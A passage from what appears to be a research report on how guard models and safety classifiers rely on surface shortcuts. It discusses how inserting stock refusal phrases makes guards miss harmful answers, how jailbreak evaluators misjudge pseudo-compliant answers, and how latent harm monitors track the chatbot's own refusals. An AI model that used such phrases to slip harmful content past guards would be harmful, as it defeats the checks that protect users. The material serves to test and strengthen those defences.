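The search starts with a language model, GPT-4o, which reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern, such as "the second sentence contains a negation", as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. Ravuru and Srivastava could therefore check every example without calling a language model again. They obtained 625 candidate patterns from 5,000 training examples, and had 172 after repairing faulty code and merging near-duplicates.

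They then tested each pattern against each label on 70% of the examples, using Fisher's exact test with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction and requiring an odds ratio of at least 1.5. A pattern also had to pass on the remaining 30%. They kept the ten passing patterns that scored best on a combination of odds ratio, precision and coverage (the share of a label's examples that have the pattern).

One of Ravuru and Srivastava's filters, which they describe as optional, discards any pattern that covers more than 90% of a label's examples, on the grounds that such a pattern is probably part of the label's definition. This filter would need changing for guard data. Every harmful answer in WildGuardMix complies with the request, so the filter would probably discard a pattern such as "the answer contains no refusal phrase", which the audit should find.

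A model that relies on a pattern should make unusually many errors on examples where the pattern is present but predicts the wrong label. For a guard model, these examples would be harmless answers that contain the template. In the first screen, both models made these extra errors for all ten patterns, but the errors could have had another cause.

To test whether the classifier uses a pattern, GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code that detects the pattern checks that it is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the edited example without being told the correct answer. If the edit fails either check, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. Ravuru and Srivastava then compare the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern before and after the edit. They count the pattern as used if the average drop is statistically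 significant and larger than 3 percentage points.

By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The verdicts were the same in all three training runs of each model. The table shows five of the patterns, and the falls appear to be for BERT.

| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Fall after removal (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Second follows from first | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
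| Second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | 11.1 | Both |
| Second sentence contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words of opposite meaning, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

The odds ratio was a poor guide to reliance. The largest fall came from word overlap, with an odds ratio of only 3.49, while neither model met the standard for reliance on the pattern with the highest ratio. However, the test of that pattern had only 27 edited pairs and about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. Its average fall of 7.4 points was close to the 7.9 points for negation, which Ravuru and Srivastava could confirm with 421 pairs. They conclude that the models probably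 don't rely on the pattern, but the data seems too thin to tell.

The differences between the two models are better evidence that a model does not necessarily use every pattern associated with a label in its training data. BERT and RoBERTa trained on the same examples, but RoBERTa showed no reliable response to three patterns that BERT used.

In two sentiment datasets of film reviews, words such as "stupid" and "superb" had odds ratios averaging about 5. Ravuru and Srivastava had enough examples to test whether BERT used 13 of these patterns, and it used none. Removing the words changed the predicted probability by less than one percentage point on average, presumably because the rest of the review still expressed the same opinion. The test used a single training run.

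On CivilComments, by contrast, both models used all ten patterns. Six of these were mentions of demographic groups, which the search found without any demographic labels. Removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering the predicted probability of toxicity by about 66 percentage points. Some of that drop may be correct, because a comment may be less toxic without its insults.

The method depends on the quality of the edits. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. Edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for any one of them. The search misses anything that a line of code can't express, such as a writing style or a topic. It should find a compliance template easily, and deleting an opening phrase is a simpler edit than most of those in the study.

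Gardner and colleagues had earlier tried a cruder check, giving two fine-tuned models single words as the entire input. On SNLI, words with high z-statistics raised the probability of the associated label by 8 to 15 points more than words with low ones. On a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was only 2 points. They caution that a model may treat a word differently in a normal sentence.

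### Stock phrases in a safety dataset

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search, without the edits, on RewardBench2, a benchmark for the reward models that score a chatbot's answers during training. Each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. In the safety portion, the odds ratios for the preferred answer were 25.5 for apologetic words such as "sorry", 15.6 for opening with an apology or refusal, and 161 for a refusal phrase in reply to a request for personal information.

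In the mathematics portion, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step", which is close to a compliance template, had an odds ratio of 22.7 for the preferred answer. So a helpful opening can predict approval in one part of a benchmark while an apology predicts it in another. A developer who pooled the two parts could miss both associations or misjudge their strength, so it makes sense to audit each source and risk category separately as well as the whole dataset.

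These figures describe preferences rather than harm labels, and Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on the benchmark. Even a ratio of 161 does not show that the phrase would affect a particular model's output, since BERT did not rely on sentiment words with odds ratios of about 5, and RoBERTa did not rely on patterns that BERT had learned from the same data. Similarly, Feng and colleagues describe the guard-model errors they measured as "consistent with" the imbalance in the training data, but they did not retrain a classifier on corrected data to see whether the errors went away.

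## Inserting and removing phrases to test a trained classifier

A tester can check whether a trained classifier relies on a phrase the audit flagged by running it on the same prompt and answer with and without the phrase. If the verdict changes but the correct label doesn't, the cause is either the phrase or the editing itself. Adding an unrelated sentence in the same place shows the effect of editing alone.

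Comparing answers that contain the phrase with answers that don't is less reliable, because the two groups also differ in topic and content. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) show how misleading this comparison can be for guards that approve or block an AI agent's next action. Among recorded safe steps, Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74.5% of those containing a tag that marked text from outside sources, and 0.4% of those without it. When they reworded only the tag in a sample of safe steps, the share blocked fell by just 16.7 points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the edit renamed the tag instead of removing it. But GPT-5.6 Luna showed a similar pattern, with a gap of 10.5 points between the two groups and no average change after the rewording.

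### Counting flips on harmful answers

Feng and colleagues used a paired test to measure how often a stock refusal hides a harmful answer. Their detection failure rate (DFR) is the share of truly harmful answers whose verdict flips from harmful to unharmful after a phrase is inserted:

DFR = (1 / |D|) × Σₓ maxₚ F(x, p)

D is the set of harmful answers. F(x, p) is 1 if the classifier flags answer x but not the same answer with phrase p inserted, and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, an answer counts once if any of the phrases removes its flag.

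Testing several phrases therefore raises the DFR even if none of them has a special effect. For the 8-billion-parameter (8B) version of Llama Guard 3, three unrelated control sentences each changed between 1.4% and 2.1% of the verdicts, but 4.3% of the verdicts were changed by at least one of the three. A fair comparison needs as many control sentences as test phrases, and Feng and colleagues used three of each.

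The DFR also can't exceed the classifier's recall, because only harmful answers that the classifier originally caught can become misses. WildGuard caught 67.4% of the harmful answers in one test set, and its DFR there was 37.7%. The refusal phrases thus made it miss about 106 of the 190 answers it had caught, or 56%.

### What refusal phrases did to nine guard models

The audit covered nine models from six families. The three refusal cues came from the most common refusals in WildGuard's training data. The three controls were the sentence about Paris, "Here is the information you requested", and "This topic involves safety considerations", which mentions safety without refusing anything. Feng and colleagues inserted each sentence at the start, middle or end of the answer, always between existing sentences. They used 282 harmful answers from WildGuardTest and 394 from Aegis2 Test. The table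 gives the results in percent for insertions at the start of the WildGuardTest answers.

| Guard model | Recall before insertion | DFR, refusal cues | DFR, controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1 | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2 | 18.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
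| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

WildGuard and GuardReasoner were trained on the datasets in which almost every refusal of a harmful prompt is labelled unharmful, and they have the highest DFRs among the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The two Nemotron models were trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it, which has more varied safe answers, and their DFRs stay close to the control rates. One would expect this pattern if the training data caused the shortcut. But the models also differ in their underlying language models and training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

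Model size also seems to affect DFR. Llama Guard 3 1B, whose training data is undisclosed, had a higher DFR than GuardReasoner 8B. In the three families with two sizes, the smaller model had the higher DFR in 16 of 18 comparisons across test sets and positions, and the average difference within each family was 6 to 7.5 points. This may not hold for other kinds of judge. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) inserted phrases into answers and had 11 general-purpose language models compare the answers for safety. The larger models were not consistently more robust.

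The effect of the phrase's position varied by classifier and dataset. WildGuard's DFR on WildGuardTest fell from 37.7% with the phrase at the start to about 19% with it in the middle or at the end, but on Aegis2 Test it was between 55% and 59% in all three positions. Llama Guard 3 1B's DFR on Aegis2 Test rose from 8.1% at the start to 39.1% at the end. That is still lower than WildGuard's, but Llama Guard had caught only 48.7% of the harmful answers before the insertion, so a refusal at the end made it lose about 80% of its correct detections, compared with 70% for WildGuard.

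These results matter for compliance templates because a chatbot may also end an answer with stock wording, such as "Let me know if you'd like more detail". A tester who tested only openings could miss the classifier's reaction to closing phrases.

### Harm verdicts and refusal labels can change separately

A simple explanation for the flips is that the inserted phrase makes the guard model classify the answer as a refusal, and the model then labels refusals unharmful. Five of the nine models also output a refusal label, so Feng and colleagues tested this by counting how often the same phrase, again placed at the start, changed both labels on the same WildGuardTest answer.

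| Guard model | Harm verdict flips to unharmful | Refusal label flips to refusal | Share of harm flips with a refusal flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 26.5% | 33.3% | 61.6% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 13.5% | 17.5% | 65.5% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 9.9% | 9.6% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 7.0% | 10.7% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 3.1% | 9.9% | 18.6% |

The harm figures are averages over the three phrases, so they are lower than the DFRs, which count an answer if any phrase changes its verdict.

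For every model, the refusal label was more likely to flip when the harm verdict also flipped. But more than a third of WildGuard's harm flips, and about four-fifths of Qwen3Guard 8B's, happened while the model still labelled the answer a compliance, so checking refusal labels is no substitute for checking harm verdicts. The same should apply to compliance templates, since a guard model could correctly label a recipe a compliance with and without "Sure, here is", but still change its harm verdict when the phrase is added.

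### The untested direction

One of the controls, "Here is the information you requested", is a compliance template. It never made WildGuard miss a harmful answer that WildGuard had caught without it. With 282 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of such misses has an upper end of about 1.3%, which is fairly good evidence that WildGuard does not treat that sentence as a sign of safety.

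A classifier that treats a template as a sign of harm makes different errors. The table shows which flips each reading should cause.

| Edit | Template read as harmful | Template read as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Add it to a harmless answer | Unharmful to harmful | Harmful to unharmful |
| Add it to a harmful answer | Unharmful to harmful | Harmful to unharmful |
| Delete it from a harmful answer | Harmful to unharmful | Unharmful to harmful |

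Feng and colleagues report only cases where the predicted label on a harmful answer flips to unharmful. No published paper appears to report how often a compliance template makes a guard model flag a harmless answer. Feng and colleagues could have tested this on the compliant answers among the 1,406 and 458 unharmful ones in their test sets.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) includes a comparison that is close to a phrase-insertion test. The researchers made base models begin their answers to unsafe prompts with chosen words, then labelled the results with WildGuard. Among the answers that it did not count as refusals, WildGuard labelled 62% harmful when the models chose their own opening and 77% when they had to start with "Sure,". But the opening also affects what a model writes next. WildGuard labelled answers that began with "Okay" harmful 69% of the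 time, but only 1% of the time when a blank line came before the word. WildGuard is very unlikely to react so strongly to a blank line, so the answers themselves must have differed. Deleting "Sure," from the finished answers and running WildGuard again would separate the word's effect on the classifier from its effect on the rest of the answer.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant paired each answer with a copy of itself that ended "Is there anything else I can help you with?" and asked 11 judges which was safer. The correct response was a tie. Eight judges favoured one version by no more than 5 points overall. Claude 3 Haiku favoured the copy with the added offer by 10 points, while GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet favoured the original by 14 and 17. A friendly stock phrase can therefore count for or against an answer, depending on the judge. But the judges were comparing near-identical texts, and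 the researchers chose the phrase because it often follows a refusal. When the judges compared answers from two different models, adding the offer changed a model's win rate by at most 2 points.

Testing only harmful answers can miss an effect. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested Haiku on 64 agent steps, half of them safe. Replacing the tools' names with meaningless codes raised the share of safe steps it blocked by 22.9 percentage points, and rewording the tag lowered it by 16.7. Haiku still blocked every unsafe step, so a test on unsafe steps alone would have found no effect. The sample is small, with 95% ranges of about 6 to 39 points for the codes and 6 to 30 for the tag.

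A model's results on harmful material may not predict how it compares with other models on harmless material. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added harmless reference documents to the text that guard models read. Llama Guard 4 was the least robust on unsafe queries but changed the fewest verdicts on safe ones. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of audio chatbots, compared a language-model judge with human annotators on 500 answers and found 43 false alarms and 3 misses. All the false alarms were on answers that refused and then discussed the topic harmlessly. A check of only the harmful answers would have found 3 of the 46 errors.

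### A test of both directions

The counterpart to DFR is the false-alarm flip rate, the share of truly unharmful answers whose verdict flips from unharmful to harmful after a phrase is inserted. To measure it, a tester collects answers that comply with benign prompts and do not already open with a template, then runs the classifier on the originals, on copies with a template added, and on copies with an unrelated sentence added.

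The tester deletes the template from a second group, made up of harmful answers that open with one, to see whether the classifier still catches them. Deletion may also make an answer start abruptly, so the tester should make another set of copies that replace the template with an unrelated sentence. If verdicts change after deletion but not after replacement, the classifier was probably reacting to the abrupt start.

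In an invented example, a tester does this with 1,000 harmless answers and 500 harmful ones. The classifier originally flags 20 of the harmless answers and 400 of the harmful ones.

| Answers | Edit | Unharmful to harmful | Harmful to unharmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmless | Add template | 38 | 6 |
| 1,000 harmless | Add unrelated sentence | 9 | 7 |
| 500 harmful | Delete template | 5 | 22 |
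| 500 harmful | Replace template with unrelated sentence | 6 | 20 |

The false-alarm flip rate is 3.8% (38 of 1,000), compared with 0.9% for the unrelated sentence. Six answers flip the other way, so the false-positive rate rises by 3.2 points, from 2.0% to 5.2%. The net change shows how many more false alarms users get, but the separate counts are also worth reporting because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the net change.

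Deleting the template from harmful answers lowers recall from 80% to 76.6%. Replacing it has nearly the same effect, so the abrupt start left by deletion is not the main cause. The classifier relies on the template as evidence of harm for some of its correct detections. Training it to ignore the template could therefore lower recall unless it also learned to judge those answers by their content.

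A rise of 3.2 points matters when most answers are harmless. If half of the roughly 6,750 harmless answers in the test set that Mishra and colleagues built contained the template, the template would cause the hypothetical classifier to raise about 108 extra false alarms.

### Whether the flips could be chance

A confidence interval shows how precisely the test measures the rate. For 38 flips in 1,000 answers, the 95% interval is 2.8% to 5.2% using Wilson's method, which works better than the usual textbook formula for rates near zero. This assumes the 1,000 answers are a random sample of the answers the tester cares about.

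To test whether the phrase has a net effect, we can use McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. It ignores the answers whose verdicts stay the same. If the phrase made no difference on average, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × P(X ≤ min(b, c)), where X ~ Binomial(b + c, ½)

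with a maximum of 1. For the template, b is 38 and c is 6, and the p-value is about one in a million. For the unrelated sentence, the split of 9 to 7 gives p = 0.80. Deleting the template from harmful answers gives p = 0.0015, and replacing it gives p = 0.009.

The tester should compare the template with the control directly, because a significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other do not prove that the two differ. The same test can be applied to the two versions of each answer, one with the template and one with the unrelated sentence. In the invented data, the classifier flags 52 answers with the template and 22 with the unrelated sentence. If 16 answers are in both groups, 36 are flagged only with the template and 6 only with the unrelated sentence, which gives p = 0.000003. The difference is 3.0 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 4.3.

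On WildGuardTest, the refusal cues changed 17 of Qwen3Guard 8B's verdicts and the controls changed 11. Whether that difference is statistically significant depends on how many of the same verdicts both changed. The p-value would be 0.03 if all 11 were among the 17 and 0.35 if none were. Feng and colleagues do not publish the overlap or any confidence intervals, so it is unclear whether refusal phrases at the start of an answer affect this model more than other sentences do. For WildGuard, the overlap makes no practical difference because the refusal cues changed about 106 verdicts and the controls changed 2.

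Small tests can easily miss a real effect. Even if every flip goes the same way, a test needs six to get below the usual 5% significance threshold, because five give a p-value of 0.0625. At a false-alarm flip rate of 3.8%, a tester would need about 160 harmless answers to expect six flips, and more to be confident of seeing six or to allow for flips in the other direction.

When a tester adds five templates to each of 1,000 answers, the 5,000 results are not independent, since an answer near the threshold may flip with all five. A bootstrap can account for this. The tester repeatedly draws 1,000 answers at random with replacement, keeps all five results for each, and recalculates the rate. The spread of these rates gives the interval. Demirkiran and Ernstberger resampled 10,000 times, keeping steps from the same interaction together.

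Some classifiers also give different verdicts on identical input. Most of the judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested were stable, but Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o changed their verdicts between runs 3.1% to 5.7% of the time, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. These rates are as large as the effect in the invented example. When testing such a model, the tester should run each version several times and compare how often the model flags it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger made three calls per version and mixed the versions in random order, so that a change in the service during the test would not affect only one version.

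### Edits that change more than the phrase

A flip is an error only if the edit leaves the correct label unchanged. As the lock example showed, whether it does can depend on the policy when the prompt is harmful, so it makes sense to start with benign prompts and report results for harmful ones separately.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. People then labeled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels, and the new labels matched the old ones for 99% to 100% of the answers. Yet the share of harmful answers that WildGuard missed rose from 2% to 12% for the stories, and Llama Guard 3's false-positive rate rose from 12% to 18%. With 50 answers under each label, these are net changes of only five and three answers, but the check makes it unlikely that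 the rewriting caused them by changing whether answers were harmful.

Checking a random sample of edits is less useful when flips are rare. If none of 100 randomly chosen edits had changed the correct label, the true share of edits that do could still be as high as 3.6%, nearly enough to account for the 3.8% rate in the invented example. The annotators' time would be better spent reading every answer that flipped, 44 in this case, mixed with some that did not so that they can't guess which are which. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not run such a check. Their new tag described the outside text as untrusted more explicitly than the old one, so part of Haiku's response may have been reasonable.

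Edited answers can also read unnaturally, and the classifier might react to the oddity. For example, many chatbot answers already begin with a greeting, and a chatbot would rarely write "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" before "Of course!". Control sentences help only if they are about as odd as the template. A remark about Paris before a chicken recipe is odder, so using it as the only control could make the template's effect look too small. A plain sentence on the topic, such as "This recipe is for roast chicken", would be a useful second control. Deleting templates that the chatbot wrote is often more natural, provided the tester removes the whole sentence and not just its first words. Agreement between the insertion and deletion results is therefore better evidence than either alone.

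The prompt can also affect the results, especially with streaming classifiers. In one of Lenin and colleagues' intermediate models, 37.4% of false alarms came within the first three tokens of the answer, before it had much content. If the prompt has already pushed such a classifier close to flagging the answer, any opening sentence may trigger a flag. A template and an unrelated sentence would then cause similar numbers of flips, which is another reason to compare the two directly. The classifier may also flag the original answer before any edit, in which case a flag on the edited version doesn't count as a new false alarm.

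### Untested phrases and verdicts that do not move

A low flip rate may only mean that the tester chose the wrong phrases. When Feng and colleagues increased the number of refusal cues from three to six, WildGuard's DFR barely changed (from 37.7% to 38.1%), but GuardReasoner 1B's rose from 21.7% to 28.1%. The existing evidence on compliance templates comes from one rather formal sentence. A classifier that ignores "Here is the information you requested" might still react to "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide".

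Good phrases to test include those found by counting phrases in the training data and the openings that the deployed chatbot writes most often. Developers who plan to retrain the classifier should reserve some phrases for the final test. Otherwise, they could teach it to ignore the phrases used in retraining without finding out that it still reacts to similar ones.

Counting flips also misses changes that do not cross the threshold, as mentioned earlier. If the classifier provides probabilities, the tester can instead measure the change in log-odds for each answer:

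shift = ln[p_after / (1 − p_after)] − ln[p_before / (1 − p_before)]

Suppose a template raises the classifier's probability of harm from 2% to 15% for a chicken recipe and from 45% to 55% for an article on knife safety. With a threshold of 50%, only the article's verdict flips, but the log-odds rise by 2.16 for the recipe and 0.40 for the article. Averaging the log-odds shift over many answers, and subtracting the average shift for the control sentences, reveals effects that counting flipped verdicts would miss. Ravuru and Srivastava similarly measured paired changes in probability instead of counting flips.

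For a guard model that writes its verdict as a word, the tester can use the probability the model gives to "unsafe" as the verdict. This works less well for models such as GuardReasoner that write their reasoning first, since the reasoning may already have determined the verdict. Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", provides a coarser measure. A move from "safe" to "controversial" can reveal a shift even when the operator's settings allow controversial answers through.

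Another option is to test answers close to the threshold, such as harmless advice on medicines or knives. More of them will flip, so a small test has a better chance of detecting the shortcut. But the flip rate will overstate the problem in ordinary traffic, where most harmless answers are recipes and emails that the classifier would pass with or without the template. Borderline answers are therefore better for finding out whether the classifier reacts to a phrase, and a random sample of traffic is better for estimating how many false alarms the phrase causes.

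## Test sets that separate compliance from harm

Phrase insertion tests only the phrases that a tester thinks to insert. A labelled test set can expose a compliance-template shortcut without the tester having to guess the phrase, but only if it contains the right kinds of answer and the tester scores each kind separately. Otherwise, a classifier can get a high F1 score while flagging most of the harmless answers that use the template.

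### How one score hides a failing cell

The table gives invented results for a test set of 4,000 answers. Its mix resembles Case B, with many refusals and few benign compliances.

| Cell | Answers | Errors | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, unharmful | 1,800 | 9 | 99.5% |
| Benign compliance with template, unharmful | 60 | 45 | 25% |
| Benign compliance without template, unharmful | 140 | 7 | 95% |
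| Harmful compliance with template | 1,800 | 18 | 99% |
| Harmful compliance without template | 200 | 80 | 60% |
| All answers | 4,000 | 159 | 96% |

Accuracy and F1 are both 96%, but the classifier flags three-quarters of the harmless answers that use the template and misses 40% of the harmful answers that lack it. These two groups make up 6.5% of the answers and account for 79% of the errors. The overall scores are still high because refusals and templated harmful answers make up 90% of the set, and the rule "template means harmful" classifies nearly all of them correctly.

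The same classifier would do very badly on the invented traffic used earlier, where 4,800 of 10,000 answers are benign compliances with the template. If its error rate in each cell stayed the same, it would flag about 3,950 answers, of which only about 182 would be harmful, giving a precision of 4.6% and an F1 score of about 9%. Only the mix of answers has changed, so error rates by cell predict performance in a new setting better than F1 does, provided that the answers within each cell are similar in both settings.

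Results for each cell should include the number of answers and errors as well as the error rate. With 45 errors in 60 answers, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 63% to 84%, which is enough to show a serious fault but not to measure it precisely. To estimate an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, a tester needs roughly 460 answers in the cell.

Worst-group accuracy, here 25%, is a useful summary, but it can be misleadingly low when cells are small. If a classifier's true accuracy were 95% in each of eight cells, and each cell had 60 answers, its lowest score would average about 91% by chance. Testers should therefore recheck a weak cell on fresh answers. The gap between 25% and 95% among the benign compliances is too large to be chance, but the templated answers might also differ in topic or length. Inserting and deleting the template would show whether it causes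 the gap.

### The cells a test set needs

The cells described earlier combine the prompt, the type of answer and the label. To detect this shortcut, a tester also has to split the compliant answers into those that use the template and those that don't.

| Prompt | Answer | Correct label | Error that the cell can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Compliance with template | Unharmful | The template causes false alarms |
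| Benign | Compliance without template | Unharmful | Something else causes false alarms |
| Either | Refusal | Unharmful | The classifier flags refusals |
| Harmful | Compliance with template | Harmful | The classifier takes the template as a sign of safety |
| Harmful | Compliance without template | Harmful | The classifier needs the template to recognise harm |
| Harmful | Looks compliant but contains nothing harmful | Unharmful | The classifier equates compliance with harm |
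| Either | Refusal that also contains harmful content | Harmful | The classifier trusts the refusal cue |
| Benign | Compliance with harmful content | Harmful | The classifier relies on the prompt |

Several well-known benchmarks lack the first two cells because they measure how chatbots respond to harmful requests. They therefore can't show how often a classifier flags answers to harmless requests, such as a request for a recipe. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) uses two sets of human-labeled answers, JailbreakQR and JailMeter-Eva. Both contain only harmful questions, and JailMeter-Eva also leaves out refusals. SORRY-Bench, which compares chatbots on 440 instructions, also has only unsafe prompts.

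XSTest and OR-Bench include safe prompts that sound dangerous, but they were built to measure how often chatbots refuse such prompts. So anyone using them to test a response classifier would need to collect answers to the prompts and label those answers for harm.

Mishra and colleagues built a corpus that comes closer. Its test portion has 422 benign and 578 malicious prompts, each with labelled answers from seven chatbots. However, they define harm as compliance with a malicious intent, which mostly excludes harmful answers to innocent questions, such as advice to keep cooked rice on the counter for a week.

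A short program can mark which answers use a template by checking their opening and closing sentences. The tester can then choose answers with and without the template that match in topic and length. It is harder to get enough examples of the rare combinations of template use and harmfulness.

### Why harm and refusal stay entangled

Research on Latent Guard, a different kind of monitor, shows how difficult it can be to find the missing examples. Latent Guard classifies a prompt by comparing the chatbot's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading the prompt, with the average activations for harmful and for harmless prompts. The original method computes these averages from 100 harmful prompts that the chatbot refused and 100 harmless prompts that it answered. Harm and refusal coincide in all 200 examples, so they don't show which of the two the monitor should detect.

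The recipe's enrichment step adds more harmful prompts to the pool of harmful examples, including both prompts the chatbot answered and prompts it refused. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated this step with 15 chatbots. The chatbots had answered almost none of the harmful prompts in the source benchmarks, so there were few answered prompts to add. After enrichment, refused prompts still made up at least 95% of the harmful set for 14 of the 15 chatbots. The step changed the AUC on a test set of reworded prompts by no more than 0.006.

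They also tested whether a monitor's score follows harm or refusal. Using only harmful prompts, they measured how often a prompt that the chatbot refused scored higher than one that it answered (the AUC). A score that tracked harm alone should give an AUC near 0.5. Latent Guard's median AUC was 0.71 when it read the activations at the end of the user's request and 0.90 when it read them just before the reply.

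Prompts that sound worse are also more likely to be refused, so a monitor can have an AUC above 0.5 without detecting the chatbot's decision. A word-based classifier with no access to the chatbots scored 0.62. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar therefore compared only prompts that the other chatbots refused equally often. The monitor's AUC fell to 0.59 at the end of the request but stayed at 0.76 just before the reply, which suggests that the later reading follows the chatbot's own decision.

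The team set each monitor to raise as many false alarms on reworded prompts as the chatbot's own refusals did. At that setting, the refusals caught a median of 32% of the harmful prompts, while Latent Guard caught 23% using the earlier activations and 44% using the later ones. Across 38 versions of such monitors, every one that clearly beat the refusals on the full test set also followed the chatbot's decision. Such a monitor is a weak independent check because it tends to miss the harmful prompts that the chatbot answers.

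These monitors read prompts, so the results do not show how response classifiers treat compliance templates. But a tester can apply the same method to responses by taking only the unharmful ones and measuring how often a compliant response gets a higher harm score than a refusal. If this frequency, the AUC, is well above 0.5, the score rises with compliance, or something linked to it, even when there is no harm. The tester can then narrow down the cause by comparing unharmful compliant responses with and without the template.

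### Answers that only look compliant

The crayon guide to forging a concert ticket belongs to an especially useful cell, in which the prompts are harmful and the answers comply but are harmless. A classifier that equates compliance with harm will flag every answer in this cell.

Some chatbots produce such answers regularly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes chatbots trained to be less harmful by penalising signs of harm in their activations. The trained chatbots rarely refused outright. Some changed the subject to something harmless, and others showed what the paper calls pseudo-compliance, in which an answer appears to do what the user asked but gives no usable instructions. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one offered a tutorial on a "bomb dish" and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of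 the answers from the versions the researchers selected, so a classifier that passed only refusals would flag nearly all of their harmless answers.

A tester cannot identify these answers by searching for refusal phrases. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar report an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts. None of the replies contained a phrase from a standard refusal list, but only 13 gave harmful help, so labelling them all as harmful compliances would have been wrong about 90% of the time. Most of the other 122 were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals worded differently.

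Research on jailbreaks has the same labelling problem, because an evaluator must decide whether an attack drew out harmful content or only the appearance of it. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from attacks on five chatbots and used a language model to pick out five kinds of failed answer. It then measured how often six evaluation systems counted these failures as successes. The table gives the rates in percent.

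| Evaluation system | Agrees, then refuses | Gives only general advice | Restates the request | Garbled text | Misunderstands the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | 7.7 | 35.8 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 72.7 |
| Compliance keywords | 84.6 | 61.6 | 33.7 | 44.7 | 65.8 |
| PAIR | 16.9 | 10.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 11.8 |
| HarmBench | 30.8 | 13.3 | 63.6 | 36.3 | 22.2 |
| StrongREJECT | 21.5 | 24.6 | 16.5 | 11.4 | 38.8 |
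| GuidedEval | 5.6 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 7.1 |

The compliance-keyword system is a hand-written version of the shortcut, since it counts an attack as successful if the answer contains a word such as "Sure". It misclassified 84.6% of the answers that agreed to help and then refused. It also counted many garbled answers, such as "Sure!" repeated over and over, as successful attacks. These errors show what happens when someone deliberately uses compliance wording as a test for harm, but they don't show that trained classifiers learn to do the same.

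The systems that use language models did better, but their weaknesses differed. HarmBench accepted 63.6% of the answers that only restated the request, while StrongREJECT did worst on answers that misunderstood the request. StrongREJECT scores answers partly on how specific and convincing they are, so a detailed guide to dismantling a bomb could score well even though the user asked how to make one.

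Huang and colleagues' GuidedEval gives the judge a checklist for each question, listing the things and actions that a harmful answer must contain. Checklists average 4.3 items, and the score is the share of items present, so an opening such as "Sure, here is" does not raise it. The comparison somewhat favours GuidedEval, because its designers chose the types of failure, and a few of the answers contained some harmful information. The first column may also be based on few examples, since its percentages are consistent with a group of only 65 answers.

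With this stricter scoring, the most successful attack scored about 30%, although the success rates claimed earlier for some attacks were above 90%. The fall reflects more than past misjudgement, because GuidedBench also changed the questions and gives partial credit. An answer with half the listed items counts as half a success.

### How jailbreak evaluators compare on human labels

In September 2026, Mu compared six evaluators against human labels. HarmBench uses a trained classifier. JailbreakBench uses a language model to give one overall verdict, and JailbreakRadar uses one to give a verdict on each of three criteria. StrongREJECT first checks for a refusal and then rates the answer. JADES divides the harmful question into smaller questions and scores how well the answer addresses each. JailMeter extracts the relevant passages before judging them. All except HarmBench used the same model,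 a version of Qwen3.8-27B altered so it would not refuse to judge harmful text. Differences among those five should therefore come mostly from their methods.

JailbreakQR has 400 answers, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva has 330 answers and no refusals, and human annotators labelled 73 of these answers as successful attacks. The table shows three evaluators' results on JailMeter-Eva, with counts calculated from the published percentages. The last row is a hypothetical evaluator that rejects every answer.

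| Evaluator | Successes found | Successes missed | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 67 | 6 | 10 | 95.2% | 89.3% |
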